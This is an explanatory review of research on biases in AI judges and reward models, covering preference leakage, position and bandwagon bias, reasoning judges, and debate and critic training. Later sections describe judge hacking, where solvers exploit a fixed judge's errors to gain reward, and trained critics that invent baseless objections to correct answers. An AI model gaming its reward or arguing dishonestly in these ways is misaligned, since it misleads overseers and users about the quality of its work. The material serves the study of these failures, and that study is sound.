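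The studies also measured different things. Kumar and colleagues mainly compared which prefix won, and two models can agree on the winner but differ in how strongly they prefer it. The team also asked the base models which answer was better but compared the trained models' scores, so some of the convergence may come from the change of method.

A direct test would measure both kinds of bias in the same reward models, then add training pairs in which the better answer depends on agency or communion. If the explanation above is right, far fewer than 100,000 such pairs should close the gap in values.

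Kumar and colleagues reduced prefix bias by adding three copies of each training pair with randomly chosen prefixes and leaving the preferred answer unchanged. A random prefix doesn't predict which answer is better, so training doesn't teach the model to reward it. This greatly reduced the prefixes' effect on accuracy, with little loss of accuracy overall, and training with racial prefixes also somewhat reduced the bias from gender prefixes. But developers can only do this for features they already suspect of causing bias.

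### When the judge is related to the data's author

Many developers train models on answers written by another model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked whether a judge favours a model trained this way, the student, when the judge is related to the model that wrote the data. The judge and the writer are related if they are the same model, if one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or if they belong to the same family, as two versions of GPT do.

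In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues used each set of answers to train one copy of Mistral 7B and one of Qwen2.5-14B. The same three models then compared the trained copies' answers on the benchmarks AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

On AlpacaEval, the choice of judge decided which Mistral student won:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
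|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, and let A(i, j) be the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The preference leakage score is

½ × [(W(i, i) − A(i, j)) / A(i, j) + (W(j, j) − A(j, i)) / A(j, i)].

GPT-4o's student averages 45.95%, and its teacher's figure is 9.15 points higher, which is 19.9% of that average. Gemini's student averages 54.05%, and its teacher's figure is also 9.15 points higher, which is 16.9% of that average. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%.

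When the two students' win rates add up to 100%, the formula simplifies to D / [4A(1 − A)], where D is the difference between the two judges' win rates for one student and A is their average. For evenly matched students, the score equals D. If one student's average win rate were 20%, the same D would give a score about 1.6 times as large, so scores for uneven pairs can exaggerate the bias.

The next table shows the scores averaged over both benchmarks.

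| Models that wrote the data and judged | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage exists in most pairs, but all the large scores involve Gemini. A pair's score doesn't identify which judge is responsible, so the researchers had people compare the students' answers to 100 questions. Measured against those human judgments, Gemini was the most biased towards its students, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. The results are strong evidence that leakage can happen, but weaker evidence that it is common.

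Leakage was higher when the writer and judge were more closely related, at least for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with Mistral students, which Li and colleagues used for most of their further tests. The leakage score was 23.6% when the same model wrote the data and judged. The preference survived a second round of training. When new students were trained on data written by the first students, the score was still 19.3% with the same prompts and 22.3% with different ones. The score was 8.9% when newer relatives of the two writers (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) judged instead, and 2.8% with older ones. The older judges were also weaker, so their verdicts may have been less consistent, which would also lower the score.

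Most of the leakage seems to come from the written answers. When GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between the student's own answers, and the student learned from those choices, the leakage score fell to 5.2%. This student had first learned from human-written answers, which may account for some of the drop. Mixing in other data reduced leakage roughly in proportion, and no share of the related model's data was clearly small enough to be safe.

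The judges favoured their students' answers even though they did about as well as guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to identify those answers. A small classifier could tell the three students' answers apart 82.4% of the time, so they did have distinctive features. Having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style lowered the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%. Leakage was also smallest on questions with definite answers, such as maths problems, where style should matter less.

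### Judges that learn from another judge

Developers who want a cheap judge often train a small open model on evaluations written by a stronger "teacher" model, usually GPT-4. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that such a judge also tends to favour answers written by its teacher, a tendency they call teacher preference bias.

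Researchers trained Mistral 7B judges on different teachers' evaluations of the same answers. One test compared the judges' verdicts with human ones on MT-Bench. Another used part of OffsetBias, a dataset of paired answers. GPT-4 deliberately wrote the worse answer in each pair, for example by going off topic or including false facts, and other models wrote the better one.

| Evaluations used for training | Accuracy on MT-Bench | Accuracy on OffsetBias |
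|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 32.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo's | 69.5% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B's | 71.5% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4's | 70.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4's, corrected with GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4's, corrected with Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6% | 37.3% |

The judge that learned from GPT-4 chose GPT-4's flawed answer about 82% of the time. The untrained Mistral model also chose it 68% of the time, so not all of this is bias from the teacher. Because GPT-4 wrote every flawed answer, the test can't distinguish a preference for GPT-4's writing from a general tendency to choose polished but flawed answers. Adding equally polished flawed answers from another model would help distinguish the two.

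The bias could come from GPT-4's verdicts or from the written feedback that explains them. Liu and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the feedback by keeping only examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had reached the same verdict. The gap between the resulting judges shrank from 8.7 to 5.0 points on one training set but grew from 6.1 to 7.3 on the other. The feedback therefore seems to pass on some of the bias, but this comparison leaves the role of the verdicts unclear.

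Their correction, AGDe-Judge, uses a second, smaller model as an assistant. The assistant judges the same pairs of answers as GPT-4, and the researchers train an auxiliary model on the pairs where the two models agree. The auxiliary model estimates the quality gap between the two answers in each pair, and the researchers discard pairs without a clear winner. For the remaining pairs, the assistant lists serious flaws in both answers and rewrites GPT-4's feedback to account for them. The new judge learns from the verdicts on the kept pairs and the revised feedback.

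With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, the correction raised accuracy on OffsetBias from 18.2% to 39.1%, so the judge still preferred the flawed answer most of the time. Filtering the verdicts alone raised accuracy to 27.4%, and revising the feedback alone raised it to 33.5%. With a stricter threshold for a clear winner, accuracy reached only 23.9%.

A simpler remedy, training the judge only on Qwen's evaluations, did almost as well on this test (36.0%, compared with 37.3% for the full correction with Qwen as the assistant). The full correction did better on some other benchmarks, including a set of human preferences from Chatbot Arena (60.8% against 56.5%), so GPT-4's evaluations were still useful. Liu and colleagues tested only one biased teacher, GPT-4.

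### One developer for every step

A developer may use its own models to write the training data, to serve as the base for the reward model and to act as the final judge. The same preference can then enter at each step. Christian and colleagues give a standard formula for the ideal result of training on a reward, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(β × reward), where β sets the strength of the training. Suppose a model is twice as likely to give an answer about freedom as one about love, and a reward model with the same base scores the freedom answer 0.7 higher. With β = 1, training doubles the odds to about four to one, while a reward model with no preference would leave them at two to one. A judge from the same family might then count the change as an improvement.

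None of these studies ran the whole process, so nobody knows how much the biases add up in practice. The biases could also partly cancel out, since models from one developer don't always share the same preferences.

Developers have a practical reason to keep a reward model closely related to the model it trains. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that even high-scoring reward models often failed to improve a model in training if the two had started from different models. But a close relation may also let a judge pass on preferences that nobody can see in the data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained small models on a judge's scores for lists of invented syllables or numbers. They found that the judge's preference for an animal could pass to a model with the same base, though the effects were small and they detected no transfer from judges in another model family.

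A judge from another developer is a useful check, but it isn't necessarily independent. If it was trained on GPT-4's evaluations, it may favour models trained on GPT-4's outputs, and developers often don't disclose what they trained their models on. Models from different developers also share many errors. For preferences such as love over freedom, there are no reference answers to check the judge's verdicts against.

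## Does reasoning before the verdict make a judge fairer?

A judge may write out its own reasoning before it gives a verdict, which gives it a chance to check the answer for itself. It may also read the reasoning that the judged model wrote before answering. This provides more evidence, but it also makes a wrong answer more likely to look right.

Some evidence suggests that a judge's own reasoning could make it fairer. In the DERELAB experiments, reasoning almost eliminated Qwen3-32B's failure to give up conclusions that new facts had undermined. Studies of judges give conflicting results on how far this benefit extends.

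### Two comparisons of reasoning judges

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared two models that reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70b, with three that don't, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 is naturally paired with DeepSeek-V3, and R1-70b with Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was retrained from. The judges picked the better of two answers in four human-preference datasets, and the correct one of ten options in factual questions from MMLU-Pro.

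In one test, the prompt falsely claimed that most people favoured the wrong answer. On the preference data, this cut accuracy by an average of 32.5 percentage points for V3 and 20.5 for its reasoning counterpart, R1. Llama lost 36.5 points and its reasoning counterpart, R1-70b, lost 27.8. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to this "bandwagon" bias, but in both of these pairs the reasoning model lost less accuracy. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, lost the least, at 7.3 points.

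Reasoning models did not always do better than their counterparts. When the prompt cited an authority for a wrong answer to a factual question, R1 lost 11 points and V3 lost 22, but R1-70b lost 20 and Llama only 14. Small differences in this study mean little because scores varied a lot between experiments. With nothing added to the prompt, R1-70b answered 37% of the maths questions correctly in one experiment and 57% in another.

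Wang and colleagues also report that reasoning models prefer whichever answer comes last. R1 picked the better answer 81% of the time when it came last and 70% when it came first. For V3, which didn't reason, the figures were 89% and 55%, so its preference for the last answer was about three times as large.

They suspected that judges treat the earlier text as preliminary thinking and the last answer as its conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, and the DeepSeek models, including V3, favoured the second answer even more. Tsui had found that "Wait" could prompt a model to correct its own error, but here similar words made judges favour an answer for no good reason.

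Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off in three small Qwen3 models. They tested the models on RewardBench, where each item pairs a better answer with a worse one. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 79.1% to 89.7%. They then changed the prompts in six ways and measured how often this model's verdict stayed the same.

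| Change to the prompt | Same verdict without reasoning | Same verdict with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The answers swap places | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| 90% of people are said to prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| One answer is credited to a known model or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| One answer's author is given a demographic identity | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| An irrelevant sentence describes one answer's author | 89.2% | 93.8% |
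| The worse answer is made longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Consistency improved in all six tests, though not on every kind of question. Crediting an answer to a named author changed slightly more of the reasoning judge's verdicts on both sets of chat questions.

Much of the improvement may come from verdicts becoming steadier in general, rather than more resistant to bias. The irrelevant sentence, about volunteering at an animal shelter, changed 10.8% of verdicts without reasoning and 6.2% with it. The false majority changed 13.5% and 8.2%, only 2 to 3 points more in each case. There is better evidence that reasoning reduces position bias, since position changed more verdicts than the irrelevant sentence by 5.8 points without reasoning and 2.5 points with it.

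The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. In both, reasoning usually helped, and it helped most when the judge could work out the right answer. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the 4B model's accuracy rose from 77% to 96%, and its consistency after a swap rose from 76% to 96%. On easy chat questions, its consistency didn't change. The smallest model, at 0.6B, also improved with reasoning on easy chat questions (from 64% to 83%) and reasoning questions (from 52% to 70%), but it scored below chance on the hard chat and safety questions with or without reasoning. A judge has less to check when the verdict is a matter of preference, which may be why a false majority still swayed a fifth of R1's verdicts.

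### Position bias in models that reason

Position has its clearest effect on close choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had models choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. The models answered with a single token, so they did not reason first. Moving an option within the list could change the value a model attached to it, but this showed only when the model was nearly indifferent between the options. A judge is in much the same situation when it compares two similar answers, but usually not when one answer is clearly right and the other is wrong. The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning first helps settle such close choices on their merits.

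*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measured how much judges' assessments of a pair of answers changed when the answers swapped places. Judging without chain-of-thought (step-by-step reasoning before the verdict) always reduced the average *squared* change, even when it increased the average change. Squaring gives large changes more weight, so four changes of 2 have a higher average than changes of 0, 0, 0 and 6, but a lower average square (4 against 9). Reasoning therefore seems to have caused more extreme reversals, perhaps because a judge that starts by arguing for one side keeps doing so.

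Newer and larger models show less position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models in thinking mode perform almost equally well wherever the relevant information appears, and that position bias is generally worse in models below 32 billion parameters. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half for each of 21 judges. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3 8B. These two models differ in much more than reasoning, and a judge can score near zero yet reverse many verdicts when the answers are swapped, if it favours the first answer on some questions and the second on others.

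On difficult questions, the order of the options affects even capable judges. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges had to tell an original machine-learning research design from a version with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the clearest position effects. When it chose correctly in only one of the two orders, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, according to a check by Opus 4.7. The model could find these flaws, but whether it acted on them depended on the order. Several models were also less confident and reasoned for longer when the original design came second, even if they chose it in both orders. Because position can affect the reasoning itself, reasoning can't be relied on to correct for it.

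### Do the stated reasons produce the verdict?

Wang and colleagues read R1's reasoning after it was given a false majority claim. They describe the reasoning as starting with an independent assessment, then gradually changing its standards until those standards supported the majority's choice. A transcript alone can't show whether the reasons led to the verdict or justified one that the claim had already settled.

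Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, approached this with an experiment. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries of the same document. In most of the tests, a single language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should have been better. The texts stayed the same while the labels changed:

- Blind: the summaries have no labels.
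- Truth: one label credits a language model and the other an older summarising program.
- Flip: the two labels swap places.
- Placebo: the labels are credible-looking badges that carry no information.
- Reveal-after: the judge decides under the flipped labels, then sees the "true" ones and decides again.

A judge that relied only on the texts would give the same verdict for the same reasons in every condition. Judges that gave a direct verdict changed it 76% to 85% of the time after the reveal. They never declared a tie, so the label was the only real difference they could use to decide.

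Explanations also changed when the verdict didn't. Tapwal and colleagues report changes of between 0.75 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, but these values are hard to believe under their formula, (1 − cosine similarity)/2. A value of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, which would mean that two explanations of the same choice were close to opposite in meaning. The figures may instead be another measure the paper defines, the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. In that case most explanations changed, but it isn't clear by how much. Some rewording is also likely whenever a prompt changes, even if the judge's reasons stay the same.

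The direct judges could not have derived their verdicts from their written explanations, because the prompt asked for the verdict first. A second prompt, which told judges to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, made them easier to influence. Padding a summary with redundant text moved verdicts towards it by 9 to 14 percentage points under this prompt, compared with 4 to 11 for direct judges, and more confident wording had a similar effect. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that the criteria let the judge reward such features, for example by counting assertive wording as fluency. But this prompt's output template also puts the verdict before the explanation and has no field for notes, so the judges may have done little of the assessment beforehand.

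In a third procedure, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge must first write notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations, and can't edit them later. It then scores the summaries from these notes alone, and the scores determine the verdict. Padding and confident wording moved these verdicts by no more than 2 points, and judges changed only 5% to 22% of them after the reveal. They also declared a tie in 82% to 94% of blind comparisons. A tie is the right verdict when two summaries are equivalent, but these results don't show whether the procedure would resist the same cues when one summary is better.

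These experiments changed the labels rather than the reasons, so they can't directly show whether a judge's reasons produce its verdict. A more direct test would replace an accurate note with a false one before the judge scores the summaries. If reversing a note that should have decided the verdict didn't change it, the notes would probably be justifying the verdict rather than producing it.

### Reading the judged model's reasoning

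In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten models judge answers with and without the reasoning behind them. The judges gave their verdicts directly, so any effect came from what they read rather than from their own reasoning. The table covers 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, answered by Qwen3-8B. Its error rates are calculated from the reported shares of all answers, and d′ (discrimination) and c (strictness) are calculated from those rates. Each cell gives the result for the answer alone, then for the answer with its reasoning.

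| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 1.02 → 0.65 | −0.50 → −1.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% → 74% | 6% → 6% | 1.35 → 0.89 | −0.88 → −1.11 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 1.73 → 1.51 | −0.35 → −0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 1.49 → 1.40 | −0.62 → +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 1.88 → 1.59 | −0.37 → +0.64 |

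The weaker judges became more lenient and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Tu and colleagues say that strong judges can partly use the reasoning as evidence, but d′, which measures the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, did not increase for any of the three strong judges. They became stricter, which raised Sonnet's accuracy from 75.8% to 84.0% because only 23% of the answers were correct. If half had been correct, its accuracy would have fallen from about 81% to 74% at the same error rates. The error rates for correct answers are rough because there were only 116 such answers.

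Leniency can look like an improvement in the same way. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 94% of the answers were correct. When Qwen3-8B was shown the reasoning, it approved 99% of all the answers, and its accuracy as a judge rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. But the share of wrong answers it accepted also rose, from 40% to 87%.

Strong judges had more trouble with better-written reasoning. When DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied the answers and reasoning, every judge approved more answers, including wrong ones, after reading the reasoning. Qwen3-8B's verdicts on its own answers hardly changed when the prompt made clear that it was judging its own work, so self-preference doesn't seem to explain the effect.

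Tu and colleagues then added four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, to the beginning of the reasoning. GPT-4o's approval rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%, although 44.8% of the answers in this test were correct. Putting the statements at the end usually had less effect. False statements did not consistently lower approval more than true ones, so the judges seem to have reacted more to the interruption than to how many errors it contained.

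In the image-based study by Cai and colleagues, explanations made judges more lenient without clearly changing how well they told correct answers from incorrect ones. In one control, generic text that only looked like an explanation made judges slightly stricter (c rose by 0.08). In the other, an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter (c rose by 0.95). Judges therefore became more lenient only when the text supported the specific answer they were judging. On average, ordinary explanations had as much effect as deliberately persuasive ones.

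After reading a plausible explanation, judges also accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect", compared with 10% after the generic text. The explanations hardly affected Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts. GPT-5.6 Luna accepted fewer wrong answers and more correct ones, as a judge that used the explanations well should, but on a separate dataset the explanations made it more lenient too. Having judges solve the question themselves before reading the answer gave only limited and inconsistent protection.

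### Judges that gather their own evidence

A judge that can run code or query a database can check an explanation instead of relying on how plausible it sounds. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges trust their own evidence over a false hint. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B judged whether AI agents had completed tasks such as fixing software or moving data. The judges could see everything the agent had done and inspect the result with tools.

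Each judge assessed a task three times, and the majority verdict counted. The judge then repeated the process with a note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. When the original verdict was correct, the note was false, but judges reversed up to 40% of these correct verdicts after reading it, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved successfully, but still gave the agent a failing verdict after reading the note.

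Roughly one in ten correct verdicts flipped after a vaguer remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work. Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, which a second set of verdicts without notes would measure.

An automated reviewer compared the judges' behaviour with and without the note. In 75% of Opus's harmful reversals and 67% of Sonnet's, the judge had investigated and stated the correct conclusion before deferring to the note. The two open models more often stopped investigating too early or invented evidence for the note's claim. Longer investigations were associated with more reversals for the Claude judges and fewer for the open models. Difficult cases probably take longer and leave more room for doubt, so this doesn't show that investigating made the Claude judges more suggestible.

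In a separate test with Sonnet, a note that asserted a particular fault had a much larger effect than one that asked the judge to check for it. Confident wording and a more credible source also increased the effect. In the main experiment, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success on four of the five datasets. The exception was SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software repairs, perhaps because passing tests made it harder to persuade a judge that correct work had failed.

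Brown and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but it looks more like deference to authority, since the judge gave up a conclusion it had reached on its own. Some deference is reasonable, because an expert may have noticed something the judge missed. The simple countermeasures the researchers tried reduced harmful reversals but also made judges ignore notes that would have corrected their mistakes. A better test of fairness would be to tell the judge how often a source's earlier notes had been right, and measure whether it relied more on sources with better records.

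## What happens when debaters and critics are trained to win over a fixed judge?

In most of the experiments so far, the models could not adapt to the judge that read their arguments. When a developer trains a model with a judge's verdicts as the reward, the model gradually moves towards whatever the judge accepts, including wrong answers that the judge marks as right. Judge hacking is when a model raises its reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of improving its answers.

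### How training magnifies a small bias

Suppose a judge accepts 30% of a solver's wrong answers written in a plain style and 40% of those written in a confident style. At first, the solver uses the confident style only 1% of the time, so the judge's bias hardly matters. It raises the false acceptance rate by 0.1 percentage points.

Suppose each round of training multiplies the probability of an answer by exp(β × reward), as in the formula for ideal training given earlier. With β = 1, the odds that a wrong answer is in the confident style grow by a factor of exp(0.1), or about 11%, per round. They start at 1 to 99, are even after 46 rounds and reach 99 to 1 after 92. The judge hasn't changed, but by then it accepts nearly 40% of the wrong answers.

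The same reward also favours correct answers if the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones. Accuracy rises or falls depending on whether solving the problems or persuading the judge is easier to learn.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school maths problems, using a judge's verdicts as the reward. The judges saw no reference answers and did not change during training. The table shows how a solver with half a billion parameters changed over 150 training steps, measured on 200 new problems.

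| Judge | Solver's accuracy | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

Across 12 pairings of solver and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. The smallest solver made no detectable gain even when Wang rewarded it for correct answers, so it may have been too weak to learn much in the training time. But a 1.5-billion-parameter solver gained 5.4 points when rewarded for correct answers, so the judge's reward was what limited that model's gains.

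Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be harder to fool by the end (rank correlation −0.69), but all of them could still be fooled. On the smallest solver's training problems, the 7B judge's false-acceptance rate rose from 16% to 47%.

### Debaters on assigned sides

An opponent might expose the weak arguments that a model trained alone learns to get past the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first evidence that this works in training, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their setup was much like that of Khan and colleagues, with debaters arguing for assigned answers about a story the judge could not see.

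The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B. At each turn, one of them wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers continued the debate from each speech to the end and used the judge's final confidence in that debater's side as the reward. Training then made the speech with the higher reward more likely. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts, because the original sided with consultants 72% of the time. The debaters' training did not use the correct answers.

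The trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version it started from. The judge was also 4 points more accurate when it read debates between copies of the trained model. Consultants trained in a similar way won the judge over about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge's accuracy showed no clear trend. We would expect this if the consultants had improved equally at defending right and wrong answers, since the extra correct verdicts and the extra mistakes would cancel out.

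The two kinds of training also taught different habits. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. Trained consultants quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. The debaters' skill carried over to another judge, an untrained GPT-4o. Across versions of the debater, win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 across versions of the consultant, so the consultants had apparently learned more of what worked on one particular judge.

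It is less clear that the debaters exposed each other's errors. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% when it read two consultants' speeches for opposite answers, and 77% with a debate. The two consultants never saw each other's speeches, so most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from the judge reading both sides. The judge was just as accurate after one-round debates, which left no room for rebuttal, as after two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that refutation did not yet seem to influence the judge, although Irving and colleagues had expected debate to work because of it.

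### A solver and a critic in one model

When debaters are assigned sides, half the speeches in training defend a wrong answer, so the experiment can't show whether a model learns to give better answers of its own. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tests this with proposer-critic debate on competition maths problems, where the judge rules only on whether the solver's final answer is correct. One model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both solver and critic under different prompts. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is not trained. It solves about 67% of the problems itself, slightly more than the solver does at first, but the solver soon overtakes it.

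The judge votes eight times on each debate. The solver's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Each additional vote that a critique turns against the answer moves an eighth of a point from the solver to the critic, so even a slightly persuasive critique can raise the critic's reward.

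The two rewards always add up to 1, so a model playing both roles can't raise their total. The model learns by comparing alternatives within a role. For each problem, training picks one turn at random, holds the earlier turns fixed and generates several versions of that turn. It then favours the versions that receive higher rewards than the others. Roughly half of each batch trains the solver and half trains the critic.

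The researchers used correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded the solver for matching the answer key. On new problems, accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

This share is a rough estimate because there was only one run with the answer key. The DeepMind team gives a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but concedes that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

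After accuracy peaked, the solver trained without a critic kept earning more reward while its accuracy fell, and the Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop, so this stability matters more in practice than the two extra points.

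Some of this stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so at any given step the solver had probably had less chance to learn the judge's weaknesses. It still learned enough to reach a higher peak. Comparing the runs at equal distances from the starting model, instead of at equal numbers of steps, would show how much the critic contributed.

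The researchers also offer a reason why judge hacking is so easy to learn. Rewards from the answer key rose much more on the training problems than on new ones, while rewards from the judge rose by more similar amounts on both. They suggest that mathematical skills are more specific to the problem, whereas a judge's weaknesses may be much the same from one problem to the next, so a solver that learns to exploit them can do so on new problems too.

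### The critic that stopped agreeing

The DeepMind team tried two prompts for the critic. The "honest broker" prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the final answer. The other told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution and never suggest that the solution was right. Training led to the same behaviour with both. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so late in training. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over ambiguous wording in the problem.

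The reward explains why the prompt made no difference. If the judge gives the solver all eight votes whenever the critic agrees, the critic gets no reward for agreeing, but gets 0.125 for a baseless objection that wins one vote in eight. The critic therefore gets less reward for conceding honestly, no matter how firmly it is told to be honest.

Training also overrode an instruction to give convincing wrong answers. The solver soon stopped following it, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as with the normal prompt, evidently because correct answers were easier to defend.

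The untrained critics in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues were free to agree, and they overlooked faults far more often than they invented them. A reward of 1 − r encourages a critic to object, so training would be expected to push its errors toward inventing faults. The judge therefore has to check each objection.

In early runs without a word limit, the judge often failed to do this. The critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem. In their summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers add that accuracy collapsed. They blame the judge's preference for longer text and the critic's advantage of seeing the solution before writing.

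A judge that rejects almost everything gives the solver very little to learn from. What the solver learns depends on the difference

P(accept | right answer) − P(accept | wrong answer).

If the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, the difference is 0.4. If a harsh critic lowers these figures to 40% and 10%, the difference is still 0.3, so the solver can keep improving even though the judge now rejects most of its correct work. But if the judge accepts only 2% of right answers, the difference can't exceed 0.02, and random variation in the votes would probably obscure it.

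Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, kept the solver and critic in balance. At 150 words, the critic was more aggressive and sometimes dominated, though the solver's accuracy remained stable. The limit applies only to the text the judge sees, so the critic can still reason at length in private. But some errors take more than 150 words to explain. The DeepMind team expects judge hacking by default unless something restrains the players. *SPC* (2025), which trains a critic against a separate model that plants errors in solutions, similarly warns that a critic may stop learning if the game is too one-sided.

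The DeepMind researchers are not very worried about a dishonest critic, because only the solver's first answer matters after training. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth. This is reasonable as long as the arguments make the solver more accurate. However, the critic and the solver are the same model, so the deployed model has also been trained to argue against correct answers. The researchers measured accuracy and the judge's performance, and left effects on honesty and deception to future work.

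In a separate experiment, the team trained only the critic, using the answer key. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too resistant to changing its verdict.

*MADA-RL* (2026) avoids the judge by rewarding a critic for giving correct answers where other models fail. The main part of its training signal is twice the difference between the critic's correctness (1 or 0) and the other models' average accuracy on the question. A correct critic gets 1.5 when 25% of the other models' answers are right, but only 0.2 when 90% are. A critic gains nothing by rejecting good answers. But the method needs an answer key, and a developer who has one can train the solver on it directly.

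Letting the solver reply to the critique helped when the judge was weaker but made no difference with the stronger judge. The DeepMind team weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. Critics often invented faults, and this judge was easily swayed. The solver's reply kept the judge's verdicts closer to the truth, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals made their weakest judge more lenient but no better at spotting mistakes. Leniency may still be useful when a trained critic is pushing the judge to reject too much.

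### Better answers from a judge that is losing its way

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with a less reassuring result. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that their solver became more accurate, but their critic learned to win with spurious critiques and judge hacking got worse during training. The two findings are compatible because, as explained above, a solver can keep learning from a judge that rejects many of its correct answers, as long as the judge rejects wrong answers even more often.

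The DeepMind team notes that Wells and colleagues used easier maths problems, which their starting model could already largely solve and their judge could largely assess. The team thinks this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens, to leave it some room for improvement. The DeepMind study differed in using harder problems and more capable models, and in updating all of the model's parameters.

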